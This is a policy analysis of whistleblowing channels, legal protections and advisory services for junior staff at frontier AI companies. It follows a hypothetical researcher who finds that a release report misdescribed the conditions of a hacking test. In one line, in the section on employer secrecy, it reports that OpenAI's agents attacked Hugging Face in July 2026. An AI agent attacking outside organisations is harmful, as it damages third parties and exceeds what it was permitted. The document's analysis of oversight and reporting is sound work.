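| | OpenAI: misconduct | OpenAI: safety concern | Anthropic: breach of the RSP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives it | Manager, HR, Legal, Compliance, security investigators or Integrity Line | Compliance, directly or through the Integrity Line | RSO or another executive |
| What happens | Investigation if the allegation is credible | Review with subject experts | Investigation |
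| Time limits | Acknowledgement in 2 business days, update in 30 days | None stated | "Promptly" |
| When the board hears | Possibly, if serious | If Compliance escalates it | Quarterly, and promptly if a substantiated report involves a material risk |

Anthropic's default recipient may have a personal interest in the outcome. Under the RSP, the RSO approves relevant decisions to develop or release models, receives reports of noncompliance, and interprets the policy. If the faulty release report helped win approval, confirming the researcher's complaint would mean the RSO had approved a model on bad information. Even an honest RSO could find that unwelcome. But the RSO also understands the tests and has the authority to act, so a fix may be more likely than with a recipient who has no stake in the matter.

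If the researcher realises this problem exists, she can avoid it by choosing the other executive. When a report concerns the RSO's conduct, Anthropic promises that at least one recipient will be a member of the board. In December 2025, according to AIWI, such reports went to Anthropic's president. A president who also sits on the board would satisfy the newer rule, but a researcher who reads "a member of the Board" might imagine a director from outside the company.

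At OpenAI, the compliance team has less reason to defend a particular release, because its job is to oversee how concerns are handled. But it depends on others for technical judgement. Two of the three places it can escalate a concern are inside management, so a concern about a release could return to the people who approved it. The third is the board committee, but a researcher has no stated right to insist that the team escalate a concern there.

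Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* criticised OpenAI's earlier policy because reports went through the legal team, which would also have to respond on the company's behalf. Under the revised policy, Compliance oversees the process, but staff can still report misconduct to Legal. How far this removes the conflict of interest depends on whom Compliance answers to, which the policy doesn't specify.

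Routine reviews by outsiders could give people who report concerns some of the cover that random checks provide in theory. About once a year, Anthropic commissions a third party to check whether it has followed the RSP's main procedures. In November 2026 OpenAI announced that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, four organisations that study or test AI models, would assess its work from inside the company. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes employee discussions among the protocols. An annual review is too infrequent to provide much cover, and the reviewers might never open the logs. Assessors who work on site could provide more, if they choose what to look at and can talk to junior staff without a manager present.

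### Retaliation and performance management

OpenAI's definition of retaliation includes dismissal, demotion and reduced responsibilities, as well as subtler treatment such as deliberately isolating someone because they raised a concern. It excludes "honest feedback or performance management".

The exclusion is sensible because, without it, someone who expected a bad review could report a concern and then call the review retaliation. But a manager who wants to punish a junior researcher will probably do it through feedback and performance management, because managers use those powers every day.

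Suppose the first-year researcher reports the mismatch in March and receives a poor rating in September. Her manager writes that she is slow and distracts her colleagues. OpenAI's policy has no test for whether such feedback is honest. An investigator could compare the rating with earlier ones, ask the manager for examples from before March, and see how the manager rated people with similar results. These checks would work better for a senior colleague with five years of good reviews than for her, since she may not have had a review before.

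For certain kinds of misconduct case, such as harassment or retaliation, OpenAI may contact the person 30 to 45 days after the investigation closes to ask whether they have suffered reprisals. If an investigation closed in April, that conversation would take place in May or June, months before the September rating. The policy doesn't mention a follow-up for safety concerns, which get no formal investigation and so have no closing date to count from. She could still report the rating as retaliation herself, which would start a new misconduct case.

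Even with a stronger definition, retaliation would be hard to prove. In January 2026, OpenAI dismissed a safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. OpenAI said the reason was sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. In *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) discuss her case and argue that almost nobody could prove that such a dismissal was retaliation, and that the remaining staff will draw their own conclusions. Koch founded AIWI, which campaigns for stronger protection, but the point about proof doesn't depend on whether OpenAI or the executive is right.

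Both companies protect people who report concerns that turn out to be wrong. At OpenAI, good faith requires only a reasonable belief that misconduct may have occurred or that a safety concern needs more attention. OpenAI withdraws protection from people who report what they know to be false or misleading. This should reassure a newcomer who fears she has misread the logs about formal punishment, though it can't do much about embarrassment.

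### What other developers publish

In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, surveyed what each company had made public. Google DeepMind had no public whistleblowing policy and hadn't explained why, but Google's general code of conduct describes several ways to raise a concern and promises no retaliation, for both employees and the extended workforce. Meta's code of conduct referred to a "Whistleblower and Complaint Policy" that the institute couldn't find. Meta did publish its harassment policy and a link to its hotline.

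xAI had published no policy either. It stated that its employees have protections for telling government agencies about imminent threats to public safety. That wording would be of little use to the first-year researcher, whose understated test result may be serious without being an imminent threat. She would need to know whether xAI protects reports of anything less urgent, and to whom inside the company she could make them.

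Among the Chinese companies, Alibaba tells employees in its code of ethics to report violations to a compliance officer and promises no retaliation. The institute found no public policy at DeepSeek or Z.ai. The French company Mistral says it has a formal policy and an anonymous channel, according to the institute's later survey, but it hasn't published the policy.

A general code of conduct can protect someone who reports a safety problem, but a junior researcher has to guess whether it applies. A code that covers fraud, harassment and breaches of company policy clearly covers a falsified release report. It may not cover an honest dispute about whether a test was strong enough, and a newcomer may not want to ask HR whether her concern is covered.

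Applicants face a similar difficulty. A doctoral student with offers from OpenAI and Google DeepMind can read OpenAI's procedure, including its weaknesses, before she signs. She would have to ask Google DeepMind about its procedure, and might worry about how a recruiter would take the question.

### How outsiders grade the policies

The most detailed assessment is in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July. It scores each company from 0 to 10 on 29 criteria in five groups: reporting channels, protection of reporters, investigations, governance of the reporting system and provisions specific to AI. Most of the criteria come from an international standard, guidelines from the International Chamber of Commerce and the EU's whistleblowing directive. The institute gave a 0 where it had no information. The table compares the overall averages with those in the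 institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* (2025), from the previous November.

| Company | November 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 4.7 | 5.7 |
| Google DeepMind | 4.9 | 5.6 |
| OpenAI | 4.8 | 5.4 |
| Meta | 2.2 | 4.7 |
| xAI | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Alibaba | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Mistral | not graded | 0.5 |
| DeepSeek | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Z.ai | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The gap between the top four companies and the rest is large enough to be meaningful, though it may partly reflect how much the companies disclosed. The differences among the top three are too small to rank them reliably. The institute gave OpenAI 10 in 2025 and 0 in 2026 for having a system for anonymous two-way communication, yet OpenAI's current policy describes such a system. A score of 10 would bring OpenAI's overall average to 5.6. Google DeepMind's average for AI-specific provisions is listed as 9, although all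 four of its scores in that group are 10. Correcting that would raise its overall average to 5.8 and put it first.

A company with no published policy can score well because the institute also used companies' answers to its survey, which it didn't verify. Those answers were the main source for Google DeepMind. Meta's score, which more than doubled, rests on its harassment policy and its survey answers. Some of the improvement between the two editions may therefore come from fuller answers rather than better protection. Google DeepMind got only 2 for making its policy easy for staff and others to find, which is probably the score that matters most to someone in her first month.

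Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta each received 10 for an "ombudsperson channel", but the institute uses that term for a hotline run by an outside firm, not a usual ombudsperson. The institute also gave OpenAI full marks for acknowledging reports within seven days and giving feedback within three months, but those deadlines are part of its misconduct process and wouldn't apply to a researcher's safety concern.

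All nine companies scored zero for monitoring retaliation for at least 12 months after an investigation, for measuring how well their reporting systems work and for having an outside body certify those systems. Only Google DeepMind scored above zero for letting people who report concerns appeal against the outcome, and it scored 5. By contrast, staff at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission who lose a technical dispute can appeal as a matter of course. An appeal would be especially useful at OpenAI, where a safety review can end with a finding that the right people have already made the decision.

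The institute separately collects evidence on how companies treat people who speak up. Its standard for good practice includes an anonymised survey in which at least 70% of staff agree that they can raise safety concerns without fear, and no credible case of retaliation in the past 24 months. It cites no such survey for any of the nine companies. The institute warns that Meta's enforcement of a non-disparagement agreement against a former director undermines the company's reasonable policy scores, which suggests that staff may learn little about their employer from the text of its policy.

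A panel of experts then gives each company an overall letter grade for governance and accountability. Anthropic got a B, OpenAI a C, Google DeepMind a C− and Meta a D+. These grades also cover the company's legal structure, so they don't measure its reporting channel alone.

SaferAI, another nonprofit, assesses the safety frameworks in which developers explain how they will manage severe risks. According to the institute, SaferAI's criteria include a safety-oriented culture, clear responsibility for risks and independent oversight. These criteria are useful because a developer can promise excellent tests in its framework without giving junior testers anyone to tell when a test goes wrong. But SaferAI is still assessing documents. If a company writes that it welcomes dissent, an assessor who has only the document can't see how managers respond to dissent.

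### The campaign to publish the policies

AIWI's *AI Companies* grades companies only on how much they make public, using three levels. At Level 0 a company discloses little more than the fact that it has a policy. At Level 1 it publishes the policy, including who can use it, what they can report, how investigations work and how long they take. At Level 2 it also publishes evidence of how the system performs, even if the results are terrible. This evidence includes the number of reports, the outcomes, complaints of retaliation and how satisfied reporters were.

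In July 2025 AIWI launched the Publish Your Policies campaign, which asked AI companies to reach at least Level 1. More than 35 signatories joined, including former employees of AI companies, legal experts and academics. AIWI's table lists only OpenAI at Level 1. In a December 2025 post, AIWI counted Anthropic as the second company to publish its policies, with Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and Mistral still to do so. No company in the table has reached Level 2.

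One company responded with a cease-and-desist letter, which Transformer and The Information both reported. Karl Koch told Transformer that AIWI had offered to help the company before and after the campaign began. He declined to name the company because AIWI was still trying to work with it privately. Without the letter or the company's name, outsiders can't judge what the company objected to. Transformer also reported that AIWI had contacted the company's employees to ask whether they supported internal channels, so the complaint may have been about that rather than publication.

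AIWI argues that policies contain no trade secrets and that publishing them lets outsiders find the gaps. OpenAI's case gives the second claim some support, since anyone can now see that its policy sets no deadline for safety concerns. Publication also lets a junior researcher read the policy at home, or show it to a lawyer, without opening an internal page that might record her visit.

In support of the campaign, AIWI cites figures from the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays awards to people who report financial misconduct. About 75% of award recipients in 2021 had first raised the matter inside their organisations. AIWI also reports that 95% of the retaliation cases the agency documented involved people who had reported internally first. If most people start internally, most victims of retaliation will have done so too, so the second figure is less alarming than it sounds.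 The two figures also describe different groups, neither made up of AI researchers. They do suggest that people typically report internally first, so the design of internal channels matters even to those who later go to a regulator.

AIWI supported the Future of Life Institute's research on policy quality, so their agreement that the companies disclose too little is weaker confirmation than agreement between independent groups would be. AIWI also cites a different evaluation, which covered more than 70 companies in the Netherlands and placed Google among the bottom three. The institute placed Google DeepMind near the top of its table, perhaps partly because it relied on Google's own survey answers.

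### What is known about use

No frontier AI company publishes figures on how its staff use these channels. By comparison, 54% of the 70 Dutch companies in a 2024 study cited by AIWI published statistics on whistleblowing cases. AIWI says Anthropic informally shared some information on use during a review of the RSP with METR, but AIWI's post contains no numbers. Anthropic's policy also commits the company to monitor compliance through internal and external reviews, which AIWI called a first for a frontier company.

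The number of reports alone would be hard to interpret. Two reports in a year could mean that the company has few problems, that managers settle most of them in meetings, or that nobody trusts the hotline. The share of reports made anonymously and the number of people who reported concerns and were still at the company a year later would help to distinguish these explanations. A rising share of anonymous reports, for example, may mean that staff have become more afraid.

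The most useful figure for junior staff would be the number of reports from interns, contractors and people in their first two years. A company with thousands of employees could probably publish this number safely, but in a small research group, a manager might learn from it that the only intern had used the hotline.

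## Advice from outside the company: independent experts, lawyers and confidential advisers

A junior researcher who thinks something may be wrong might want to check with an outsider before telling her employer. In 2024, staff at AI companies asked for an independent body they could consult, and several organisations now offer part of what they wanted, mostly for free.

### What the Right to Warn letter asked for

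The open letter of June 2024, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues, 2024), had 13 signatories, 11 from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind. Five of them still worked at one of the companies, and only one of those five gave his name. The letter doesn't mention anyone's seniority, so it isn't clear how many were junior. They complained that confidentiality agreements stopped them from raising concerns with anyone except the companies that might be at fault, and they asked companies to accept four principles:

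1. Companies won't make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism about risk, or withhold vested equity from critics.
2. They will provide a "verifiably anonymous" process for taking concerns to the board, to regulators and to an independent organisation with relevant expertise.
3. They will support open criticism, including in public, as long as staff protect trade secrets.
4. They won't retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

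In the fourth principle, the signatories agreed that staff should use the anonymous process first once an adequate one exists, but wanted them to remain free to go public until then.

In *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"*, the former OpenAI researcher William Saunders describes an adequate process as one in which an anonymous report goes simultaneously to every director, an official at a regulator and a technical specialist at a government body without regulatory powers. His example of a bad process is a phone line to a single director who can tell who is calling and may prefer to keep the matter quiet. He also wants the independent organisation that receives concerns to be credible enough to announce that it has received several and thinks the company is behaving irresponsibly, without revealing the details.

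### How far companies have met the four requests

The first request has had the most success. According to Sayidali and colleagues, Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the signatories, had risked nearly $2 million in vested equity by refusing to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement with OpenAI, and the company backed down after press coverage. AIWI's *Get help with your legal fees* credits his disclosure and the letter with leading OpenAI and Anthropic to cancel such agreements.

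Companies have only partly met the second request. Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* reported that when the letter appeared, OpenAI pointed to its anonymous hotline and its board's Safety and Security Committee. Anthropic has since added an anonymous reporting channel. But both companies' procedures send reports to compliance staff, executives or directors, and neither also sends them to a regulator and an independent organisation. A researcher who wants a regulator to know has to contact it herself, for instance through the European Commission's portal.

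Progress on open criticism is harder to judge. In September 2026 Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher at OpenAI, posted that he was unhappy with much of what the company did but very happy that it let him say so, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info*. OpenAI dismissed him and two other researchers soon afterward. The three argue that their abrupt dismissal could leave other staff uncertain and damage the culture that had let researchers speak up, according to Geo News' *OpenAI says it has fired three researchers for violating sensitive information policy* (2026). Even if OpenAI is right that it dismissed them only for mishandling information, a newcomer cannot check this.

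The fourth request seems the furthest from being met. OpenAI can dismiss employees for mishandling sensitive information outside its procedures, and the main US bill to protect AI whistleblowers was still pending in November 2026, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

### Asking an expert without revealing secrets

AIWI's Third Opinion service is a modest version of the independent organisation that doesn't need any company's consent. AIWI, then called OAISIS, launched it in December 2024 and promised to vet questions and pass them to outside experts anonymously (*Third Opinion Launches To Help AI Professionals Evaluate Concerning Developments*, OAISIS, 2024). The founders had spoken to more than 50 people in the field over about a year. In *Launching Third Opinion*, they describe insiders who were frustrated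 and lonely because they couldn't find out whether what they saw was worrying.

AIWI explains the process through an invented employee called Tom, whose company doesn't publish the results of its model tests:

1. Tom uses his own computer and Tor, a network that hides where a visitor is connecting from. He asks whether his lab should publish its results and receives a code for logging back in. AIWI stores no email address, so he has to keep checking for a reply.
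2. AIWI's team talks to him on an anonymous call, and together they rewrite the question. They now ask which considerations should decide whether a lab publishes its results, when it shouldn't, and what leading labs have done in public.
3. Tom suggests two researchers and AIWI suggests a third. The experts promise confidentiality before they see the question.
4. Over about three weeks, AIWI collects the answers and passes them on. Tom can ask follow-up questions, and AIWI deletes the conversation after 21 days of inactivity.

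AIWI asks people to imagine a knowledgeable colleague reading their question and to remove anything that would reveal who wrote it. It suggests disguising their writing style with a language model that runs on their own computer. It also asks them to be as specific as possible, because a vague question may get a generic answer or none. These aims conflict, especially for someone on a small team.

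The service is free and open to people who work on frontier AI "in some way, shape, or form", which should include interns, contractors and doctoral students working with a company. They don't have to name their employer, but they do have to give the type of organisation so that AIWI can choose independent experts. AIWI doesn't guarantee that it will find an expert or that the answer will be correct. It tells experts never to advise anyone to break a contract. Experts may use what they learn in their own research, provided they don't reveal that the conversation took place.

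Secrecy depends mainly on researchers leaving out sensitive details. The founders admit that a court could force them to hand over any conversation they haven't yet deleted. AIWI also warns people who ask it to recommend a support organisation not to describe their concern, because those conversations aren't legally privileged. Whistleblower Netzwerk, a German nonprofit, hosts AIWI. AIWI says it has no ties to any AI lab or government, but it doesn't name its funders in its description of itself.

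### Lawyers and support organisations

A lawyer can hear details that Third Opinion tells people to leave out. AIWI recommends consulting one before taking any action, partly because even an internal complaint can lead to retaliation. It adds that a lawyer can bring in a technical expert under the same attorney-client privilege. AIWI estimates that legal fees in a retaliation case commonly run from $20,000 to $200,000, so free help matters most to people early in their careers.

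Psst, a nonprofit for workers in technology and government, offers free legal advice through an encrypted system called the Safe. A worker can ask to speak to a lawyer immediately, or deposit information and wait. If the information matches someone else's, Psst's lawyers ask whether the worker wants advice on proceeding together, according to AIWI's *Psst*. This resembles the escrow that Ayres and Unkovic proposed in 2012, with Psst's lawyers as the intermediary. Psst also takes concerns about conduct that may be legal, which suits disputes over AI safety.

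A matching system has to keep out people who only pretend to work at a company. Harvard's Applied Social Media Lab designed a way for depositors to prove where they work while revealing as little else about themselves as possible (*Identity verification and collective safety with Psst*). Jennifer Gibson, Psst's co-founder and legal director, told TIME that she would like a closed language model to do the matching so that she wouldn't see a deposit until it had a match.

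Psst received about 100 requests for support in its first year, and 55 employees used a test version of the Safe, Gibson told the Global Investigative Journalism Network in *New Tools to Reduce the Risks for Whistleblowers*. The system had found at least one match. If it found only one, between two people, the other 53 users (96%) had none, compared with 74% of complaints in Ayres and Unkovic's simulation. The comparison is rough because many of Psst's users weren't waiting for a match. Most people wanted to speak to a lawyer right away, and the vast majority wanted to remain anonymous. So far the service seems to have met a demand for lawyers more than for matching.

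LASST, a nonprofit founded in 2024, is the most specialised of the legal funds. It covers legal costs for people who raise concerns about AI safety, and its lawyers give free, privileged advice. According to AIWI's *LASST*, employees, contractors and other insiders are eligible and don't have to prove financial need. The fund can pay for technical consultants as part of a legal case but not for living expenses, which might worry an intern more than a senior engineer with savings. It is unclear whether the fund is still active, because AIWI presents it as open but Civic Tech Field Guide's *AI Safety Whistleblower Legal Defense Fund*, a directory entry last changed in April 2026, lists it as inactive.

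The other organisations handle many kinds of wrongdoing. The Signals Network can pay for lawyers, living expenses, security and mental health support. Whistleblower Aid represented Frances Haugen, who disclosed internal documents from Facebook. The Government Accountability Project has defended whistleblowers for more than 40 years. The table is based mainly on the profiles in AIWI's Contact Hub.

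| Service | Who can use it | Cost to the user | Legal privilege | Usage figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third Opinion | People working on frontier AI, and lawyers or journalists helping them | Free | None claimed | Not given |
| Psst | Current and former insiders in technology and government | Free | Yes | About 100 requests in its first year |
| LASST | AI insiders with legal issues in the US | Free advice, grants for legal costs | Yes | Not given |
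| The Signals Network | Whistleblowers in technology, healthcare, government and other sectors | Free | Yes | About 40 cases in a year, a third in technology |
| Whistleblower Aid | Insiders in technology, government and other sectors | Free, except for a small share of any SEC award | Normal for its lawyers' clients | About half its cases in technology |
| Government Accountability Project | Corporate and government whistleblowers in the US | Reduced rates, sometimes free | Normal for its lawyers' clients | Over 8,000 people in 40 years |

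Psst, LASST and the Signals Network all allow an anonymous first consultation. There are fewer specialised options outside the United States. AIWI lists Psst's coverage as the US and Britain in one place and as global in another, so a researcher in Paris would need to ask Psst whether it covers France before relying on it. Protect advises on about 3,000 cases a year in Britain, though probably few of them have much to do with frontier AI.

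None of these figures separates junior from senior staff. They measure demand for advice, but don't show whether it led anyone to a better decision. Finding that out would require at least asking people afterward whether they dropped the concern, raised it at work or went to a regulator. Even that would be difficult for Third Opinion, which protects users by deleting conversations and keeping no way to contact them.

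### The first-year researcher asks for an opinion

Suppose the researcher goes to Third Opinion. Her first draft describes exactly how the release report differs from the logs. She can't send it, because anyone who had read the release report could guess the company, and her manager could narrow the source to three people.

With AIWI's help she asks instead how much tools and repeated attempts usually change the results of tests for hacking ability, and when a difference in the test conditions would be serious enough to correct a published result. Three weeks later two experts reply. Both say that tools can turn a failing model into a passing one, and that a developer should correct a report that gets the test conditions wrong. (These answers are as invented as she is.)

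She has learned that the problem matters without risking a foolish question in front of the people who decide her pay. She can also explain the problem better, so her manager may take her more seriously.

But the experts can't tell her whether another team ran the full version later, because the answer is in the company's records. Outside advice is therefore less valuable than in the earlier example, where an expert cut her chance of being wrong from 0.40 to 0.10. Suppose instead that the 0.40 comes from two independent doubts: a 0.25 chance that another team ran the full test, and a 0.20 chance that the missing tools made no real difference. The chance that she is right on both counts is 0.75 × 0.80, or 0.60.

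A perfect outside expert can remove only the second doubt, which leaves a 0.25 chance that she is wrong. If she then uses the anonymous hotline, the expected value of a fix is 0.75 × 1/4 × 20, or 3.75 weeks' pay. Her costs are 2 for reprisal, 0.25 for embarrassment and 2 for effort, a total of 4.25. The balance is −0.5, compared with +0.4 with the better-informed expert and −0.4 with no expert. On these numbers, she no longer gains by reporting even if the expert agrees with her, and consulting the expert leaves her slightly worse off than using the hotline alone.

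The consultation could be useful even if the experts told her that the tools made little difference. She could stop worrying about the model, although someone should still correct the error in the release report.

She might show an expert the logs to settle the other doubt, but her contract probably forbids it, and she could lose her job. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers after accusing them of, among other things, sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation, according to the Wall Street Journal's account in Sinkewicz (2026), *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information*. The published reports don't identify the information or the organisation, so it is impossible to judge how closely the researchers' conduct resembled a request for advice.

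Using a lawyer reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Privilege protects the conversation, but it doesn't automatically permit a client to take the employer's documents. The support organisations seem aware of this. LASST asks people not to include anything in their first message that might breach a duty of confidentiality, and Psst asks for details of the concern but no attachments, according to AIWI's *Psst.org*. The researcher should ask a lawyer what she may share before she shares it.

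### The employer's case for secrecy

Companies have good reasons to control who sees test records. Logs from a hacking test may contain working attacks, and a description of a model's weak safeguards could help someone get around them. Competitors would also like to know how a company trains and tests its models. Once a document leaves the company, the employer can't be sure who will read it or how well they will protect it, even if the first recipient is honest.

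An employer also can't easily tell a worried researcher from someone using a safety concern as cover. Saunders, who campaigned for more openness, gives the example of an employee who fills in a whistleblowing form with trade secrets unrelated to any concern, hoping they will leak. Financial Express reports that OpenAI's research leaders defended the dismissals, writing that their work required "a high degree of trust" and that they would continue to forgive good-faith mistakes.

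These reasons don't justify keeping everything secret. Saunders distinguishes trade secrets, which would help a competitor copy a system, from the much larger category of confidential information, which can include anything a company hasn't published. Knowing that a model had no tools during one test would hardly help a competitor build anything. A broad confidentiality agreement would still stop the researcher from discussing that fact outside the company, whereas the letter's third principle would allow it.

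A company can also authorise outsiders to see sensitive material. After OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI let staff from METR and a researcher from Redwood Research work in its offices for six days, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak Of Confidential Data*. A company could give a few outside advisers similar clearance and let staff consult them in confidence. These advisers would depend on the company for access, and perhaps for money, so staff would need to know that the company couldn't remove them for giving unwelcome advice.

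### Advisers inside the company

An ombudsperson could also look into the doubt that outside experts can't resolve. The International Ombuds Association bases its standards on four principles: independence, impartiality, informality and confidentiality. Independence means that the ombudsperson, though still paid by the company, usually reports to someone at the very top, so the researcher's manager can't demand to know who came to see them.

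An ombudsperson must be impartial, so they wouldn't argue on the researcher's behalf that the test was too weak. They could press for a fair process, for example by asking that someone who didn't sign the release report answer her question. Because their role is informal, they can't order a correction, so at OpenAI she would also have to contact Compliance if she wanted an official review.

With the researcher's permission, the ombudsperson might ask the head of testing how the company checks release reports against the logs, and request the records for the last five releases. Asking for five would make it harder to tell which release had prompted the request. If the records showed that another team had run the full test, the researcher could drop the matter and nobody else would learn her name. But an ombudsperson might not have clearance to see the logs or enough technical knowledge to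 understand them, and executives could refuse to provide them.

Before describing a dangerous model, she should ask how the ombudsperson interprets the exception to confidentiality for imminent risks.

A confidential adviser has a narrower role, and might help the researcher write a report but wouldn't approach the head of testing for her. Many universities have such advisers, and England's health service has a related role, the Freedom to Speak Up Guardian. Either could ease the researcher's fear of embarrassment, since she could rehearse her concern with someone who has no say over her pay.

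It is unclear whether any frontier AI company employs an ombudsperson who follows the profession's standards. The "ombudsperson channels" in the Future of Life Institute's scores are hotlines, so they don't show whether any company does. The official procedures at OpenAI and Anthropic don't list an ombudsperson among the people who receive reports, but either company could still have one, because an ombudsperson wouldn't accept formal reports.

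Schuett, Reuel and Carlier (2023), in *How to design an AI ethics board*, propose giving a similar task to an ethics board, a group that a company sets up to promote ethical behaviour. Their example is an engineer who finds a severe safety flaw and whose research lead threatens to fire them for speaking up. The ethics board could take the case to the company's directors, ideally those responsible for risk. It could also tell the engineer how to get legal help, or even advise them to go to the press or a government agency.

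The board's main advantage is that the engineer could share sensitive facts with less risk of a breach, because the board would belong to the company or have a contract with it. If it were independent of management, staff might trust it more than other parts of the company. It would also have more influence than an ombudsperson because it could take sides.

Schuett and colleagues say the idea depends on staff trusting the board and knowing that it protects whistleblowers, and on at least one member having relevant experience. They call the role very promising but warn that it "could easily make things worse". For instance, a board that advises on releases might have approved the release the researcher is questioning, which would give it the same conflict of interest as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer.

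Ethics boards can also be short-lived. Google closed its external AI council a week after announcing it. At Axon, which makes tasers, nine of the eleven members of the ethics board resigned after the company announced plans for taser-equipped drones in schools without consulting them. A company that used such a board to receive concerns would need to decide in advance who would take over open cases and protect the names of those who had raised them if the board collapsed.

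## Statutes and contracts: what the law protects and what employers forbid

No single law protects AI staff everywhere, so a lawyer advising the first-year researcher will ask where she works, as well as what she has signed. In California, the relevant statutes are SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier developers, and section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, which applies to every industry. The EU's Whistleblower Directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since 2 August 2026. In Britain, the relevant law is the Employment Rights Act 1996. The United States has no federal law designed for private-sector AI staff, though a pending bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would create one.

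None of these texts has separate terms for junior staff. The law protects an intern, a contractor or a doctoral student only if its definition of a protected person includes them.

| Law | Who qualifies | Which concerns count | Who may receive them | Remedies for retaliation | Anonymous internal channel required? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Employees responsible for critical safety risks | Catastrophic danger, breaches of the state's frontier AI rules | State attorney general, federal authorities, superiors, some colleagues | Court orders, legal fees, other state remedies | Yes, at large developers |
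| Section 1102.5 | All employees | Breaches of any law or regulation | Government agencies, superiors, colleagues with power to act | Damages, legal fees, penalty of up to $10,000 | No |
| EU Directive | Workers, contractors, trainees, volunteers, applicants | Breaches of the AI Act and other listed EU laws | Employer, national authorities, EU bodies, sometimes the public | Compensation and interim relief under national law | Confidential channel from 50 workers; anonymity varies by country |
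| UK Act | Employees, agency workers, some contractors and trainees | Crimes, breaches of legal duties, danger to health or safety, and some others | Employer, legal adviser, listed regulators, sometimes others | Uncapped compensation, interim relief after dismissal | No |
| US federal bill | Current and former paid employees and contractors | Breaches of federal law, poor responses to serious danger, security lapses | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress, superiors, colleagues with power to act | Reinstatement, double back pay, damages | No |

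### California

SB 53 reserves its special protections for a small group of "covered employees." AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archived copy of the law, defines them as employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, such as a loss of control that injures someone. The first-year researcher has a good claim to qualify because she tests models for dangerous capabilities, but her employer might argue that she only runs the tests and that her manager is responsible for the assessment. A paid intern on her team might also qualify, but an engineer elsewhere in the company who came across the same logs probably wouldn't. Nor would an independent contractor, or a doctoral student whom the company doesn't employ.

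A covered employee can report a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The single-incident requirement excludes a lot of harm that is spread across smaller incidents. If a model contributed to 100 separate attacks that each injured five people, 500 people would be hurt, but no attack would meet the casualty threshold.

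A covered employee can also report a breach of SB 53's rules for developers. A developer with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework and comply with it, so it now breaks the law if it releases a model without following that framework. Developers also must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except for statements that are reasonable and made in good faith.

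The release report might break that last rule, depending on what the test measured. SB 53 counts a cyberattack as a catastrophic risk only if the model carries it out without meaningful human oversight. It counts expert-level help to a human attacker only for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. So if the researcher's test measured how well the model helps a person hack, the false description may not concern a catastrophic risk. She would then have a better case if the company's framework promised to test hacking ability with a full set of tools, because large developers also must not mislead the public about whether they follow their frameworks.

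The law protects her if she has reasonable cause to believe that a breach occurred. She doesn't have to prove it before she reports, so she could keep her protection even if another team turned out to have run the full test.

But she has to choose the right recipient. Her manager and anyone else with authority over her count. Another colleague counts only if he is a covered employee and has authority to investigate or correct the problem. Journalists and outside experts don't count, and neither does California's Office of Emergency Services, although it collects reports of critical safety incidents from the public. Section 1102.5 would partly fill that gap because it protects reports of legal breaches to any government agency. It would also protect the engineer who isn't a covered employee, but only if he reasonably believed that the company had broken a law or regulation.

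SB 53 requires large developers to let covered employees report anonymously inside the company and to send them monthly updates on the investigation. This is firmer than OpenAI's own policy, which sets no deadline for safety concerns. Officers and directors must see the reports and responses at least quarterly, except for any officer or director accused in the report. The exception doesn't cover ordinary managers, so the law wouldn't stop the manager who signed the release report from reading the complaint and working out who wrote it.

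If the researcher reported in March and received a poor rating in September, she would have to show that her report probably contributed to the rating, which is hard if she reported anonymously and her manager denies having guessed it was her. The company would then need clear and convincing evidence that it would have given her the same rating anyway. This helps a newcomer with no earlier reviews, because the company has little record to use as evidence. A court can issue temporary orders before it decides the case, and must consider whether the employer's conduct would frighten her colleagues into silence.

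From January 2027, California's attorney general must publish anonymised information each year about the reports that covered employees make. This could include the first public figures on how often AI staff use an external channel, though the law doesn't require a breakdown by seniority.

### The European Union

Of these laws, the Whistleblower Directive gives the most protection to people at the start of their careers. Article 4 covers volunteers, paid and unpaid trainees, people who work for contractors, and applicants who learn of a breach during recruitment. Article 19 forbids retaliation such as a negative performance assessment, a bad reference or a refusal to renew a temporary contract. If someone reports a breach and then suffers harm, the court presumes retaliation unless the employer proves otherwise. Each member state has written the Directive into its own law, so the details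 vary.

The European Commission's AI Act reporting tool opened in November 2025, about nine months before the Directive began to cover breaches of that Act. During those months the Commission promised confidentiality, but someone whose employer found out could rely on the Directive only if the concern also fell under another law the Directive covered, such as one on product safety. Reports to EU bodies now qualify for the same protection as reports to national authorities. A researcher in San Francisco can also use the tool, but if her employer dismissed her, she would probably have to rely on American law.

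Suppose instead that the first-year researcher works in her employer's Paris office. Article 55 of the AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them with state-of-the-art protocols and tools. A hacking test with no software tools and only a few attempts arguably falls short of that standard. Her complaint that the test was too weak is therefore a report of a possible legal breach rather than just a difference of opinion. The misdescription could also be a breach if the company gave the same account to the Commission.

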